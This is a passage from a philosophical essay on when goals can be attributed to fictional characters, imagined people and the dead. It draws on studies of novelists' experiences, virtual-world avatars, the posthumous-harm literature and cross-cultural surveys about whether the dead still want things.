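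These differences are small and come from a single story per planner. The new planner's story was also longer and included sentences such as "Aladdin wants the genie to die", so students may have identified the intentions because the text stated them. Riedl and Young acknowledge both problems but think the result would hold without them. They also noticed that readers of the conventional story tended to accept an answer as good if nothing in the story ruled it out. Those readers attributed goals to the characters even though the conventional planner hadn't represented any.

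The planner contains little information about what people are like. To get the *Aladdin* story, Riedl and Young had to add a rule that steered the search away from character goals they found unreasonable, such as Jafar's wanting Jasmine dead. The planner therefore still relied partly on their own understanding of people.

### Characters who won't do as they're told

Many novelists say that writing doesn't feel like consulting a model. Sara Paretsky said in a radio interview that her detective, V. I. Warshawski, refused to go to prison in one novel until Paretsky promised her true love. Taylor, Hodges and Kohanyi (2003) collect several such stories in *The Illusion of Independent Agency* and try to find out how common the experience is.

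They interviewed 50 people who had written fiction for at least five years, 17 of them published, and looked for moments when a writer described a character as thinking or acting independently. They found at least one in 46 interviews (92%). But on a scale that combined how often the experience came up with how intense it was, 22 writers had a minimal amount of it, 19 a moderate amount and only 5 an extensive amount. Published writers scored somewhat higher than unpublished ones (1.80 against 1.32 out of 3, p = 0.06).

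Taylor and her colleagues suggest that imagining becomes automatic with practice, as driving does. An experienced driver no longer has to think about changing gears. Similarly, someone who thinks about a character every day may stop noticing that she is making up what he says, and feel as if she is just writing it down.

Foxwell, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2020), in *‘I’ve learned I need to treat my characters like people’*, surveyed writers at the Edinburgh International Book Festival in 2014 and 2018. Of 1,486 invited guests (not all writers), 181 replied. 63% said they heard their characters' voices, and 61% described characters who acted of their own accord. Only 13% described this independence without suggesting that it came and went. For 27% it began only at a certain point in the writing, and for 22% it was occasional or they didn't specify when it happened.

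Foxwell and colleagues think that predicting a particular character becomes automatic, rather than pretending in general. We can know a friend well enough to tell what she'd say about a film without working it out, and a writer can get to know a character in the same way. This fits the large group of writers whose characters became independent only partway through a book. It also makes sense of Paretsky's negotiation with Warshawski. Paretsky wanted a prison scene, but her model of Warshawski kept predicting that she would refuse to go. The conflict was real, but it was between Paretsky's plan and her prediction, both of which were in her own head.

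Surveys like these are good evidence of how writing often feels, but they can't show that there is a second agent. A writer with a well-practised model of a character would give the same reports as a writer with somebody else in her head. Even the percentages are uncertain, because only 12% of the festival's guests replied, and Foxwell and colleagues suspect that writers who had no interest in "experiencing" characters ignored the invitation. They also point out that novelists are experts in figurative language, and they had no way to ask respondents what they meant. OnFiction's *Research bulletin minds of their own* (2008) reports that the *Paris Review* asked 33 distinguished writers about discoveries made while writing, and 30 said they had made some. These included characters behaving unexpectedly, but people can surprise themselves, as when they laugh at their own dreams.

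Some writers describe the same experience without attributing it to the character. One festival guest found talk of characters taking over "a bit cringey", but added that knowing a character better can suggest something better than the writer had planned. In *On fictional characters, free will, belief, and identity*, the novelist Lo (2014) goes further and says her characters have no minds of their own and are all parts of her. When a character seems to have one, she thinks it is only because her subconscious has developed that character more fully.

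### Players and pirates

A novelist can write about a character's desire for fame without wanting fame, but in some games the player seems to want just what the character wants. The philosopher J. David Velleman discusses *Second Life*, an online world in which each user controls a humanlike figure called an *avatar*. Users say things like "I ran all the way" when they have been sitting at a desk. Velleman thinks that the player "literally performs fictional actions", with real intentions. He rejects the obvious view that this is make-believe, like a child's saying "I'm a pirate".

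His argument starts from the differences between the two kinds of play. Children can turn a pirate ship into a spaceship by saying so, but someone who wants a ship in a virtual world has to get her avatar to build or buy one. If two children playing pirates disagree about whether a stab was fatal, they have no wound to examine and have to settle it by agreement. A virtual world contains many facts that no player made up and some players don't know, and a player who wants to see what is round a corner has to send her avatar there. The children can also drop their roles and argue as themselves, while the players are hidden behind their avatars.

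Velleman thinks this affects what the players want. A child can imagine that his pirate covets the treasure without coveting anything himself or believing anything about where the treasure is. Committed players of *Second Life* usually have the attitudes themselves instead of inventing them for their avatars. They are curious about the unexplored region, and they weigh the price of a virtual item against other things they might want to buy.

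Velleman argues that what such a player intends changes with practice. A beginner intends to press certain keys to move the avatar. With practice she stops thinking about the keys, as a typist does, and she also stops intending to control the avatar. Velleman compares her to a tennis player, who will probably miss if she tries to make her racket hit the ball, and does better to treat the racket as part of her arm and hit the ball. In the same way, the skilled player intends to run, not to make a figure run. Her intention is real, although the running is fictional because no legs move. Velleman notes that "in the fiction, she runs" doesn't capture this, because his claim relates an actual person to a fictional action.

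Velleman thinks players can really want a fictional house. He says that users have property rights in virtual goods and can sell them on eBay, and he sees no reason to doubt players who say they want such things for their own sake. He limits his claim to people who spend much of their week in the virtual world as a single, lasting avatar, and he treats make-believe and virtual play as two ends of a continuum. Someone who logs in once to play a villain for fun may have more in common with the pirate.

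If Ada spent her evenings trying to make her avatar the most famous detective in a virtual city, that goal would be Ada's. This would be true even if Velleman is wrong about the tennis racket, because an intention to make the figure run would also belong to the player.

Velleman is less convincing about players whose avatars are very unlike them. A banker with a jazz musician for an avatar tends to act like a jazz musician, and he thinks she takes on the musician's thoughts and feelings as well. His evidence is that players say "I am shy" in *Second Life* rather than "I act as if I am shy". But people often leave out such qualifications when they talk about fiction. Whether the banker becomes more relaxed or only portrays someone relaxed, the only mind involved is hers.

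The novelist is closer to the child than to the committed player. She can make Orme rich in one sentence, and she needn't want anything he wants.

### Could the imagined detective be a person?

So far the novelist's model of Orme has been something she uses. *Mental Models Of People Can Be People*, a forum post, makes the much stronger claim that a detailed enough model of a person is itself a person, with its own experiences and desires. If so, a process in her brain really does want fame while she is writing chapter three.

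The post defines a mental model as the processes and information in a brain that generate a character's behaviour. Its author used to write fiction by keeping track of a character's emotions, beliefs and situation, and letting the character's next action come to mind. The author argues that such a model doesn't seem to lack anything essential. It contains very little sensory detail, but blind and deaf people are still people, and presumably so would be someone who had no senses and received information directly through a neural interface. The model also skips between scenes, and the author sometimes rewinds and changes one, but we would still count a simulated human as a person if the computer running the simulation sometimes skipped or rewound.

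The post's argument draws on the view that conscious experience just is data that a brain uses in certain ways, though it isn't supposed to depend on that view completely. The post concludes that anyone who denies that these models can be people should have to say what the models lack. Its author thinks abandoning such a character for good is a kind of killing, and has stopped creating them.

The argument is mostly about each missing feature separately. A person can lack sight, and perhaps continuous existence, but it doesn't follow that something is still a person when it has hardly any senses, exists only for a few scenes and has only the thoughts the story calls for. The simulated human in the analogy has a complete human mind between the skips, and the dispute is about whether the novelist's model has anything like that.

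Several commenters on the post raise what seems to be a better objection, that the author's own imagining already accounts for everything in the brain that the argument relies on. One says that we imagine others in two ways, often mixed together. We can extrapolate from patterns in their behavior, which is too crude to produce a person, or we can use our own mind as a stand-in and see how it reacts, in which case the feelings are our own. Another says that she gets angry when she imagines someone angry, and that she can't be sad while her character is happy. She'd expect a real second person in her head to sometimes mishear her, get distracted, or have changed after a week in which she hadn't thought about them, but her characters just pick up where they left off.

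The post's author replies that something can be inside a mind without being part of it. If a conscious AI simulated you within its own thinking, you would still be a separate person. In an addendum, the author describes a woman with a hugely enhanced memory who works through a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a human being in her head, as one does mental arithmetic. The author thinks the simulated human would have experiences that the woman didn't feel. The author also claims to be able to imagine characters in something like pain without being in pain.

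The commenter with the angry characters accepts that a mind with different hardware could contain another person, but she doesn't think hers does. The addendum gives her little reason to change her mind, since no novelist simulates Orme's molecules. The post's author can imagine pain without feeling it, but that doesn't help the argument either. We would expect the same if the author were only representing pain crudely, as we all do when we think about a toothache without having one. The post's author also cites writers who say their characters surprise them, but automatic prediction explains this without a second person.

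None of this proves that the novelist's model of Orme wants nothing. But we already need her knowledge of people, her imagination and her plans for the book to explain what she writes, and supposing that the model wants fame doesn't explain any more of it. Even if the model did want fame, "Orme wants fame" wouldn't be about the model, because the sentence is still true when the novelist is asleep and nobody is reading the book.

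## Can a dead person still have a goal?

Unlike Orme, Zed was once alive and wanted something. Suppose he wrote his letter of instructions in March, asking to be cremated. He died on a Sunday in June without changing his mind, and that Friday his family ignored the letter and buried him. People who hear this story might say that he wanted to be cremated, that the burial frustrated his wish, and that he still wants to be cremated.

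"Zed wanted a cremation" is true because it describes what he wanted between March and that Sunday, and his death doesn't change that. Cremation was also his goal, not just something he'd have liked. Heathwood (2025) suggests in *Posthumous Harm* that it counts as one of Zed's aims because he acted to bring it about by making his wish known.

Almost everyone would also accept that the burial frustrated Zed's wish. A wish is frustrated if what was wished for doesn't happen, and this wish was about what would happen to his body. The person who had the wish doesn't have to be alive at the time, since some goals can't be satisfied until the person who has them dies. Stemplowska's *Duties to the Dead* gives the example of Chopin, whose heart could be buried in Warsaw only once he was dead. She also imagines that someone steals her unpublished novel from the publisher. Returning the manuscript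 would remove an obstacle to her becoming a published novelist, even if she had died in the meantime.

"Zed wants a cremation", said on Friday, is more doubtful. Stemplowska follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in calling wishes like Zed's *surviving preferences*, meaning preferences that a dead person had about things that can still happen. She doesn't mind if someone insists that they *were* the dead person's preferences, because she is asking whether justice should take account of them, and the answer doesn't depend on the tense. But the tense matters a great deal to whether Zed has a goal now.

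### What we can say about someone who isn't there

At the funeral, Zed's friends admire him, so it seems true that Zed is admired. Yet if death is the end of him, he no longer exists, so how can anything be true of him then? Philosophers call attributing a property to something *predication*, and *A puzzle about posthumous predication* (Ruben 1988) gave this difficulty its usual name. Ishtiyaque Haji called the puzzle unresolved in 1990, and Ruben published *A Reply to Professor Haji on Posthumous Predication* the same year.

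Zed can be admired on Friday because his admirers exist then, and their admiring him is enough. Other properties depend on more than one time. *When is Death Bad, When it is Bad?* (Fischer 2021) calls these *temporally relational*. Having a wish that goes unfulfilled is one of them, because it depends both on what Zed wanted in March and on what his family did in June.

Wanting seems different from both of these. Even in dreamless sleep, Ada still wants fame, because something in her would make her pursue it if she woke up. Zed has nothing like that on Friday, and nobody else can supply it. His sister remembers that he wanted a cremation, but her memory doesn't make it true that he still wants one.

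Some of Fischer's examples complicate this. Arguably, Aristotle is now an important, insightful and meticulous philosopher. His importance might depend on the people who read him today, but he would have been just as meticulous if every copy of his work had burned. Lecturers also say that Aristotle *thinks* virtue lies between two extremes. So the present tense can be fine for a dead person even when it describes only what he was like while he was alive.

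The sister's "Zed wants a cremation" can be understood in the same way. It is a natural thing to say to an undertaker, and correcting her would be pedantic. If she found a second letter, dated May, in which Zed asks for a burial, she would take back what she said. But she couldn't find out that he had changed his mind on Wednesday, three days after he died. If her sentence described a state Zed was in on Friday, it should at least make sense to ask whether that state had changed since Sunday.

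Even if Zed still existed after his death, that wouldn't be enough for him to want a cremation. Some philosophers, including Fred Feldman, think that a living thing can go on existing as a corpse. If they are right, Zed is in the coffin on Friday, and we can talk about him as easily as about the coffin. But he still doesn't want a cremation, because a corpse isn't disposed to pursue anything. Heathwood sets Feldman's view aside and assumes that people stop existing when they die, which makes the problem harder for anyone who thinks that the burial can harm Zed.

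Palle Yourgrau takes a different approach, which goes back to his 1987 paper *The Dead*. He separates *being* from *existence*. Yourgrau (2019), in *Nonexistence and Death*, holds that the dead have lost their existence but kept their being. Socrates doesn't exist, but there is such a person as Socrates, and we can say true things about him. According to Luper's (2019) review of Yourgrau's book *Death and Nonexistence*, Yourgrau even thinks that Socrates is still a concrete object, which has gone from existing to not existing.

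If Yourgrau is right, "Zed" refers to someone on Friday. That gives "Zed wants a cremation" a subject, but it doesn't make the sentence true. Yourgrau thinks that a person exists in a possible world only if he is alive in it, and that the same person can be alive in many worlds. In some worlds Zed survived that Sunday and still wants a cremation, while in others he survived but changed his mind on Wednesday. This doesn't show that he wants anything in the actual world, where he is dead.

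Luper has a similar difficulty with Yourgrau's claim that it is the dead person who suffers the harm of death. On Yourgrau's view, there is a world where Socrates is alive now, drinking wine with Moses. Luper finds it hard to say how Socrates's actual death harms him in that world.

### Harm that nobody feels

Philosophers have mostly discussed the wishes of the dead in a debate about harm. On the standard account of posthumous harm, an event after someone's death harms her if it frustrates a desire she had. Heathwood's impression, which isn't based on an experiment, is that most people would say events after a person's death can't harm or benefit that person. If the burial does harm Zed, it can seem that some interest of his must have lasted until Friday.

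The main argument that it harms him starts with a case about a living person. Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back but are polite to his face. He never finds out, and his experiences are no different as a result. Most people think this is bad for him anyway, so they have to reject the *Experience Requirement*, the principle that nothing can benefit or harm a person unless it changes what she experiences.

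Dees (2019), in *Primum Non Nocere Mortuis*, calls the man Michael and asks how he would react if he did find out. Michael would wish that his friends had been real friends, not that they had kept up the act for longer. As Nagel put it, learning of a betrayal makes us unhappy because the betrayal was already bad.

Dees also adapts Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, which can give a person any experiences he likes while he floats in a tank. In Dees's version, Robin connects Reginald to the machine without telling him. For the rest of his life, Reginald believes he has a loving wife, two accomplished children and a Nobel Prize. If only experience matters, Robin hasn't harmed Reginald, which Dees finds impossible to accept.

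If harm doesn't have to be felt, then Zed's feeling nothing on Friday doesn't show that the burial was harmless. Frugé's *Value After Death* quotes an example from Jeff McMahan that compares an unfelt misfortune shortly before death with one shortly after. A man is on holiday on a remote island when his life's work collapses at home on Friday. A shark kills him on Sunday, a day before the news would have reached the island. McMahan finds it hard to believe that the man's misfortune would have been any different if the collapse had come just after his death instead of just before.

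Ernest Partridge accepts that the cases should be treated alike but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks nothing can harm the dead, and infers that what never affects a living person doesn't harm her either. This is consistent, but it means that Michael's friends don't harm him. Joan Callahan also accepts the Experience Requirement.

Dees looks for a compromise. He uses "well-being" for how a person's life feels from moment to moment, and agrees that only experience can affect that. But he thinks a person's life as a whole can go badly in ways she never notices. In his example, Aunt Amy puts years of effort into a charming son and dies without learning that he is a cocaine addict who lost his job through incompetence. Dees thinks the son's failures made her life worse, and that whether anyone should have told her is a separate and difficult question.

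The Experience Requirement is a claim about harm, so Zed's wish went unfulfilled whether or not the requirement is true. Two examples from *The vulnerability of the dead* (Scarre, 2013) show that whether someone achieved a goal can be a very different question from whether they were harmed. King Priam, in one version of his story, dies happy while the Greek fleet is still at sea, but his goal clearly fails when the Greeks destroy the city and the children he lived for. The painter Vin Gough longs for praise from the critics and dies miserable in a garret. He clearly gets what he wanted when he becomes famous years later.

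How well their lives went is much less clear. Scarre thinks the disaster makes Priam's life look worse, but he finds it strained to say that the fame made Vin Gough better off. He suggests that we focus on what Priam had built and on how Vin Gough felt, and that well-being depends on both. Someone who thinks only feelings matter will say that neither man's life went better or worse as a result, but she can still agree about which of them got what he wanted.

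### Whom does the burial harm?

Another way to resist the comparison with Michael is to point out that he is alive when his friends betray him, whereas Zed is no longer there to be harmed when his family bury him. Heathwood calls this the *Problem of the Missing Subject* and traces it to Epicurus, who argued that death is nothing to us because it is never present while we are.

The argument relies on what McMahan calls the *Existence Requirement*. In Heathwood's version, an event is intrinsically bad for someone at a time only if she exists at that time. The word "intrinsically" matters because an event can cause harm to someone who doesn't exist yet. A company that dumps toxic waste near a house may harm Jules, who will be born there two years later, by making Jules ill. But the illness can't be bad for Jules before Jules exists.

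Partridge and Callahan make a similar objection about interests. As Dees summarises it, an interest has to be somebody's and can't exist after its owner has gone. Partridge still believes that people can wrong the dead, for example by slandering them. Heathwood says burying Zed could be wrong even if it did him no harm. For example, the family may have broken a promise, violated his rights, or used his property without his consent.

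Partridge and Callahan also point to the living, who set up practices such as wills because they care now about what will happen later. Dees thinks this explanation is too indirect. In one of his cases, a woman has doctors take sperm from her dead son so that she can have a grandchild, although he had never been keen on having children. Almost nobody has expectations about such cases, so there is no practice for her to undermine, but many people would still object on the son's behalf.

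Heathwood distinguishes four replies from those who think that events after death can harm the dead. The most popular, from George Pitcher and Feinberg's later work, puts the harm before death. Pitcher and Feinberg agree that nobody can harm someone who isn't there. In their view, the burial harms Zed as he was when alive. Feinberg dates the harm from when the person acquires the interest, which for Zed would be March at the latest.

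This doesn't mean that the burial in June caused something in March. Heathwood explains why with the example of Mia, a smoker who puts out a cigarette and announces that it is her last. When she smokes another five years later, this makes it true that the earlier cigarette wasn't her last, but it doesn't change the earlier cigarette. In the same way, the burial makes it true that the wish Zed had in March would come to nothing. If having such a wish is bad for a person at the time he has it, then the burial was bad for Zed in March, although nobody could have known this until June.

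Callahan objects that Zed's negligent mortician would then be to blame before he had done anything wrong. Raymond Belliotti answers that the mortician need not be to blame until he acts, even if the harm comes earlier. Scarre reports a more basic objection from Walter Glannon, that harm must be a real change for the worse in someone's body or mind. Zed's condition in March was the same however his family later behaved. But if Glannon is right, Michael's friends don't harm him either.

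Dees thinks that the defenders may avoid backward causation but still have to explain why a change of this kind is a harm. When it became true that Shakespeare had been dead for more than 400 years, this did nothing to him. A defender will say that Zed, unlike Shakespeare, cared about the fact in question. Whether that makes it a harm depends on whether an unfulfilled desire is bad for us in itself. But this reply requires only that Zed wanted a cremation while he was alive.

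In the 1970s Feinberg proposed a different reply, that the harm happens on Friday but the real victims are interests themselves. This reply comes closest to requiring that Zed still have a goal, since his interest in cremation would have to exist on Friday for the burial to harm it. But the interest would then exist without him, which Partridge and Callahan say is impossible. Feinberg gave up the idea in 1984 because it treated every interest as "a little person in its own right".

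Other philosophers choose a more durable substitute for the dead person. Daniel Sperling proposes a "Human Subject" that always exists but isn't physical. Belliotti proposes the person's biography, but he admits that making a biography worse isn't the same as harming the person. Dees compares a life to Michelangelo's *Pietà*, which a man attacked with a hammer in 1972, more than 400 years after the sculptor's death. In an earlier paper called "Permanent Value", Frugé argued that a dead person continues to exist. According to Heathwood, Frugé meant that the person exists as an abstract object.

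None of these things wants anything. A damaged statue doesn't hope that someone will repair it, and an abstract Zed would no more want a cremation than the abstract Orme wants fame. Heathwood doubts that such things can be harmed, since they aren't conscious. He also asks whether Zed would literally become one of them and, if not, why harming it would harm Zed.

Harriet Baber, and Frugé in his later work, reject the Existence Requirement. In their view, the burial is bad for Zed on Friday even if he no longer exists then. *Value After Death* defends a weaker condition, that a person can be well or badly off at a time only if he has been alive at some earlier time.

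Frugé's best argument that events after death can harm a person is the case of Aggie, who has spent a lifetime developing new kinds of farming and is now scuba diving off a remote island. On Friday the funding for Aggie's water systems disappears. Over the weekend the contracts for farm buildings fall through. On Sunday a shark kills Aggie, and on Monday the regulator bans Aggie's genetically modified tomato. Aggie never learns of any of these failures. Frugé thinks it would be arbitrary to say that only the failures before Aggie's death were harms to Aggie.

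He is right that it would be arbitrary to stop counting on Sunday night. But Pitcher and Feinberg don't have to stop there, because they can say that all the failures, Monday's included, were bad for Aggie during the years when Aggie wanted the work to succeed. They can't easily say that Friday's failure was bad for Aggie on Friday in particular, though most of us would have thought it was. Baber's view has the reverse problem. Heathwood imagines Fabienne, a new baseball fan, who hears that the Dodgers played in the 2018 World Series and starts wanting them to have won it, though in fact they lost. If harm happens when the desired event should have happened, the loss was bad for Fabienne in 2018, before she cared about baseball.

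Frugé's theory doesn't require the dead to have goals, although he says that Aggie is "still characterized by" the pursuit of agricultural innovation after death, which sounds like attributing a goal to a dead person. He compares well-being to a savings account. Someone who deposits banknotes no longer has the notes, but she keeps the money. Similarly, Frugé thinks that satisfied and thwarted desires are gone once the moment has passed, but their value to the person remains. So even someone who believes that the dead can be well or badly off now can accept that their desires are over.

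The remaining reply is that the burial harms Zed but at no particular time. Nagel suggested something like this about death itself. It can't be true of every harm, because a headache is bad for someone while she has it. A philosopher can make an exception for harms after death, but Heathwood thinks that looks ad hoc. A harm at no particular time also doesn't require the victim to want anything at any particular time. Some philosophers think posthumous ridicule is bad for people whether or not they mind it, so a harm of that kind may not depend on their goals at all.

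So none of the four replies requires the dead to have goals now, except the version of the substitutes reply that Feinberg abandoned. Someone can be quite sure that the family harmed Zed on Friday and still think that his desire for a cremation ended on Sunday.

### A poem for a funeral

If a desire can still matter after the person who had it dies, it's hard to see why it couldn't also matter after a living person loses it. Richard Brandt imagined his six-year-old son deciding that he would like to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday, but no longer wanting to by the time he is fifty. It seems silly to say that not riding it is bad for him.

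One could conclude that frustrating a person's desire harms her only if she still has the desire at that time. Whether the dead still want things would then matter a great deal. On Friday Zed doesn't want to be cremated, so burying him would not harm him. Defenders of posthumous harm therefore need another explanation of the roller coaster case.

Part of the explanation is that many desires are *conditional on their own persistence*. The boy may want the ride only if he still wants it at fifty, in which case dropping the wish cancels it. Zed's wish to be cremated wasn't conditional in this way, because nobody wants a cremation only if he will still want one when he's dead.

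But people can also abandon desires that had no such condition. When he was young, Derek Parfit wanted most of all to become a poet, and this desire didn't depend on whether he would still have it later. He lost interest, and then didn't think he had any reason to write poems. Some readers have thought that Parfit must therefore be indifferent to what happens to our desires after we die, since the dead no longer care about anything. Luper (2005), in *Past Desires and the Dead*, replies that this argument equivocates. Parfit's case does seem different from Zed's, because Zed never lost interest in cremation.

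David Boonin accepts that frustrating an abandoned desire harms a person. He distinguishes making someone's whole life go worse from making the rest of it go worse. Suppose a man spent years wanting rock music on his fiftieth birthday, regardless of what he would want by then, but now prefers easy listening. Playing him easy listening is bad for his life as a whole but good for the part he has left. Boonin thinks this conclusion sounds absurd only because we are usually thinking about the part he has left.

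Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, tests this with the example of Alex, who wants exactly one poem read at his funeral. At first he wants Maya Angelou's *Still I Rise*, but after careful thought he decides on her *On Aging* instead. In each case, he wants the poem read even if he later stops wanting it. After he dies, his family read *On Aging*.

The principle behind the usual defence of posthumous harm is that an event harms someone if she wants something to be true and the event makes it false. There is a matching principle for benefits. Applied to Alex, they give the following results:

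1. Reading *On Aging* makes it false that the family read *Still I Rise*, which he once wanted, so it harms him.
2. It makes it true that they read *On Aging*, which he wanted later, so it also benefits him.
3. If the two wishes were equally strong and alike in other ways, the harm and the benefit cancel out, and as far as these wishes go it makes no difference to Alex which poem the family choose.

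That seems wrong. If the family had read *Still I Rise* because he used to like the idea, they would have made a mistake, and the natural explanation is that his change of mind matters. Boonin's distinction doesn't help here, because Alex has no remaining life at his funeral, so both the harm and the benefit are to his life as a whole.

Asker prefers a modified principle, which Luper has also defended. It adds the condition that the person doesn't abandon the desire before the time it is about. Alex abandoned his wish for *Still I Rise*, so the principle no longer implies that ignoring that wish harms him. He never abandoned his wish for *On Aging*, since dying isn't changing one's mind. Asker calls a desire like this one *persistent*, which means only that Alex never gave it up, not that the desire still exists at the funeral.

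Boonin thinks it is ad hoc to treat giving up a desire differently from losing it in some other way. Asker defends the difference by comparing desires to promises. Suppose a gallery owner promises to show your paintings no matter what, and you later tell her that you don't care any more. Her promise no longer obliges her to show them.

An example from Parfit seems to support the opposite view. A young Russian socialist, who expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the poor, makes his wife promise to hold him to this if his ideals change. They do change, and she still seems to have a reason to give the land away. Asker suspects that she has this reason only because the poor ought to have the land. If the young man had instead made her promise to stop him from ever giving it away, and then become generous, she would seem to have much less reason to keep her promise.

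Heathwood raises a harder case for the modified principle. Suppose Brandt's son loses his wish about the roller coaster because he hits his head, not because he changes his mind. We still seem free to ignore the wish when he is fifty. Asker's case suggests the opposite. An old man chooses a poem for his eightieth birthday, then has a stroke that leaves him unable to have wishes about poetry. His family, it seems, should read the poem he last chose. Perhaps the cases differ because the son has had decades of adult wishes since he was six, while the old man's last choice is still his most recent wish about the poem. A dead person is more like the old man. But if that explains the difference, whether a desire still counts doesn't depend only on how it ended.

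Douglas Portmore raises a different worry. If Alex keeps switching between the poems and happens to die on a day when he prefers *On Aging*, it seems arbitrary for that day's preference to decide what is good for him. Asker replies that the principle describes only one way an event can harm someone, and doesn't imply that frustrating abandoned desires is always harmless. This reply is enough to defend the claim that posthumous harm sometimes happens, but it doesn't settle which poem the family should read.

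These disagreements are about which of Alex's past wishes count. Everyone involved can agree on when he had them and that he had none of them at the funeral.

### Why Orme isn't like the dead

If "Zed wants a cremation" describes no present state of Zed, it may seem to have the same standing as "Orme wants fame", since neither Zed nor Orme exists or is trying to do anything. Yourgrau is more accepting of nonexistent things than most philosophers, but he still distinguishes dead people from fictional ones. In IAI's *Do You Disappear When You Die?* he says there is such a person as Socrates but no such person as the tooth fairy. Luper reports that Yourgrau treats Aphrodite like the tooth fairy, as no part of reality at all. Presumably Yourgrau would treat Orme the same way.

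We can see the difference without Yourgrau's theory of being. Zed was a man who wanted a cremation, and he wrote a letter in March because he wanted it. Orme never wanted fame, so putting the sentence about him in the past tense doesn't make it true.

What Zed wanted is also settled, as far as it ever was. If he never thought about what should happen to his ashes, his goal didn't cover them. But anyone could have asked him in April, and his family can still look for evidence of what he thought. The novelist can still settle what Orme thinks about the bribe by writing a sequel. But if Zed's cousin forges a letter from him next year asking for a burial at sea, that won't change what Zed wanted.

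## What do people's own judgments show about the concept of a goal?

When people in an experiment attribute a goal to something, we have to ask whether their answer comes from their concept of a goal or from their other beliefs about the thing, and whether they mean it literally. Suppose Zed has died and his sister says he still wants to be cremated. Even if most people agreed with her, that might not show that the ordinary concept of a goal applies to the dead, because two people can share the concept and still disagree about Zed if only one of them believes he is in heaven. People also say things they would take back if pressed, as when a man complains that the printer is trying to ruin his day.

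### Does Bill's grandmother still want to talk to him?

Bering (2002), in *Intuitive conceptions of dead agents' minds*, asked adults which of a dead person's states continue. People who believed in some form of afterlife tended to say that hunger and perception stop at death, while emotions, desires and knowledge continue. People who didn't believe in an afterlife said the same to some extent. Huang and colleagues later found a similar pattern among Chinese undergraduates, including when they asked about someone who had been dead for two days.

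Bering's explanation is that nobody can know what it's like to be dead, so people credit the dead with whatever states they can't imagine being without. People can easily imagine not being hungry, but they find it much harder to imagine wanting nothing and knowing nothing. If he is right, these answers reflect the limits of imagination rather than what it takes to have a desire.

Bering also studied children, in work later published with David Bjorklund. In *How people perceive the minds of the dead*, Doyle and Gray describe one of the stories, in which an alligator eats a lost baby mouse. The youngest children were as likely to say that the dead mouse could be hungry as that it could know things. Older children were more likely to say that its knowledge, emotions and desires continued. But *Developing Concepts of the Mind, Body, and Afterlife* reports that most 5- to 6-year-olds in the United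 States and China said that everything stops at death. The share of American children who said that something continues rose at age seven or eight and then fell, while the Chinese children showed no such rise. The belief that something continues therefore looks more like one that American children pick up from the people around them than like part of the concept of wanting.

In the largest study, *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues questioned 10,195 adults in 24 countries. Participants read about Bill, who walked and talked with his grandmother every week until she fell ill and died. In one version a doctor tells Bill that she is dead, and in the other a priest (or the local equivalent) tells him that she is with God. Participants then answered six yes-or-no questions.

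| Question about the grandmother | Yes, overall | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she still be hungry? | 5% | 1% | 28% |
| Does she still have a functioning brain? | 11% | 3% | 42% |
| Can she still hear Bill's voice? | 33% | 15% | 52% |
| Does she still know his favorite food? | 42% | 17% | 65% |
| Does she still want to talk to him? | 42% | 18% | 72% |
| Does she still love him? | 59% | 28% | 82% |

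Since 42% said that she still wants to talk to Bill and only 11% said that her brain still works, at least 31% must have thought that she wants something even though her brain no longer works. So many people will say that someone "wants" something even after her body has stopped functioning.

It doesn't follow that they would use it for someone who no longer exists. Most of the people who said that some state continued also reported at least some belief in life after death. They presumably think the grandmother still exists and can want things. Someone who says she wants nothing may have the same concept of wanting and disagree only about what has happened to her. Only 5.8% of participants rejected an afterlife and still said that one or more states continued.

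Even those few may not have meant it literally. Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest that some people were playing along with the story, and that saying the grandmother no longer loves Bill may have felt harsh. The question about wanting has the same problem, because participants could only answer yes or no, and "She doesn't want to talk to Bill" is what we would say if they had quarrelled.

People who had read the priest's version were also about ten percentage points more likely to say that a state continues. Their concept of wanting can't have depended on which version they read, but hearing that she was with God could easily have affected whether they pictured her as still around. Astuti and Harris, in *Understanding mortality and the life of the ancestors*, found something similar in a community in rural Madagascar where ancestral practices are widespread. Participants aged eight and over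 said that death ends most bodily and mental processes, but their answers depended on whether the story was about the corpse or the ancestors.

Researchers also disagree about what people believe by default. Bering's results encouraged the view that everyone naturally thinks of minds as separable from bodies. Barrett and colleagues compared six populations, including non-Western ones, and found that in each, most answers were that the mental state in question ends at death. They concluded that people judge by default that the mind stops when the body does. Hoogeveen and colleagues' data partly support this. In 19 of the 24 countries, the most common number of yes answers was zero, and 39% of all participants answered no to every question. But the other 61% said that at least one state continues after death. For wanting in particular, 58% said no.

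Barrett and colleagues seem to be right that attributing desires to the dead isn't automatic. But the participants in the larger study were adults with internet access, so we can't learn from it whether people start out thinking that death ends everything or learn it at school. Different beliefs about death can explain nearly all of these disagreements, which matters more for the concept of a goal.

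### When a son changes the menu

Zed's wish was about what would happen after he died. None of the questions about Bill's grandmother concerned such a wish, but Doyle and Gray asked about one as part of a series of experiments on how people think of the dead.

In most of the experiments, participants read about someone's death and rated ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement was that the person is "in some way" still capable of feeling desire, and another was that he is still capable of planning. In one experiment, 101 people read about a man who was conscious when he died and another who was in a coma. They gave the first man an average rating of 4.20 and the second 3.47. Doyle and Gray call this effect "conservation of consciousness" because people seem to assume that a person's state of mind at death continues afterward.

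The words "in some way" make the statements much easier to accept, since a dead man's personality might live on in some way in his children. When Doyle and Gray left those words out and stressed that the man was dead, the averages among 336 people were only 2.64 and 2.17. Each person also read about only one death this time, so we can't be sure how much of the drop was due to the wording. Still, with the stricter wording, people mostly disagreed that the dead man had a mind. The averages combine desire with nine other things, including memory and pain, so they don't show how many people thought he still wanted anything.

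In the experiment on wishes, 112 participants read about two restaurant owners who each wanted his restaurant to stay traditional. After each man died, his son modernized the menu to keep up with trends. Participants' ratings of how wrong this was and how much it harmed the father averaged 2.87 when the father had died conscious and 2.53 when he had died in a coma. Both averages are well below the midpoint of 4, so on average participants saw little wrong or harmful in what either son did.

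The small difference between them is hard to explain in terms of goals. Both men wanted the same thing for their restaurants, and nothing in the stories suggests that one wanted it more or changed his mind. If people had considered only what each man's goal was and whether his son had frustrated it, they should have judged the two sons alike. Perhaps they found the conscious man easier to picture and sympathized with him more.

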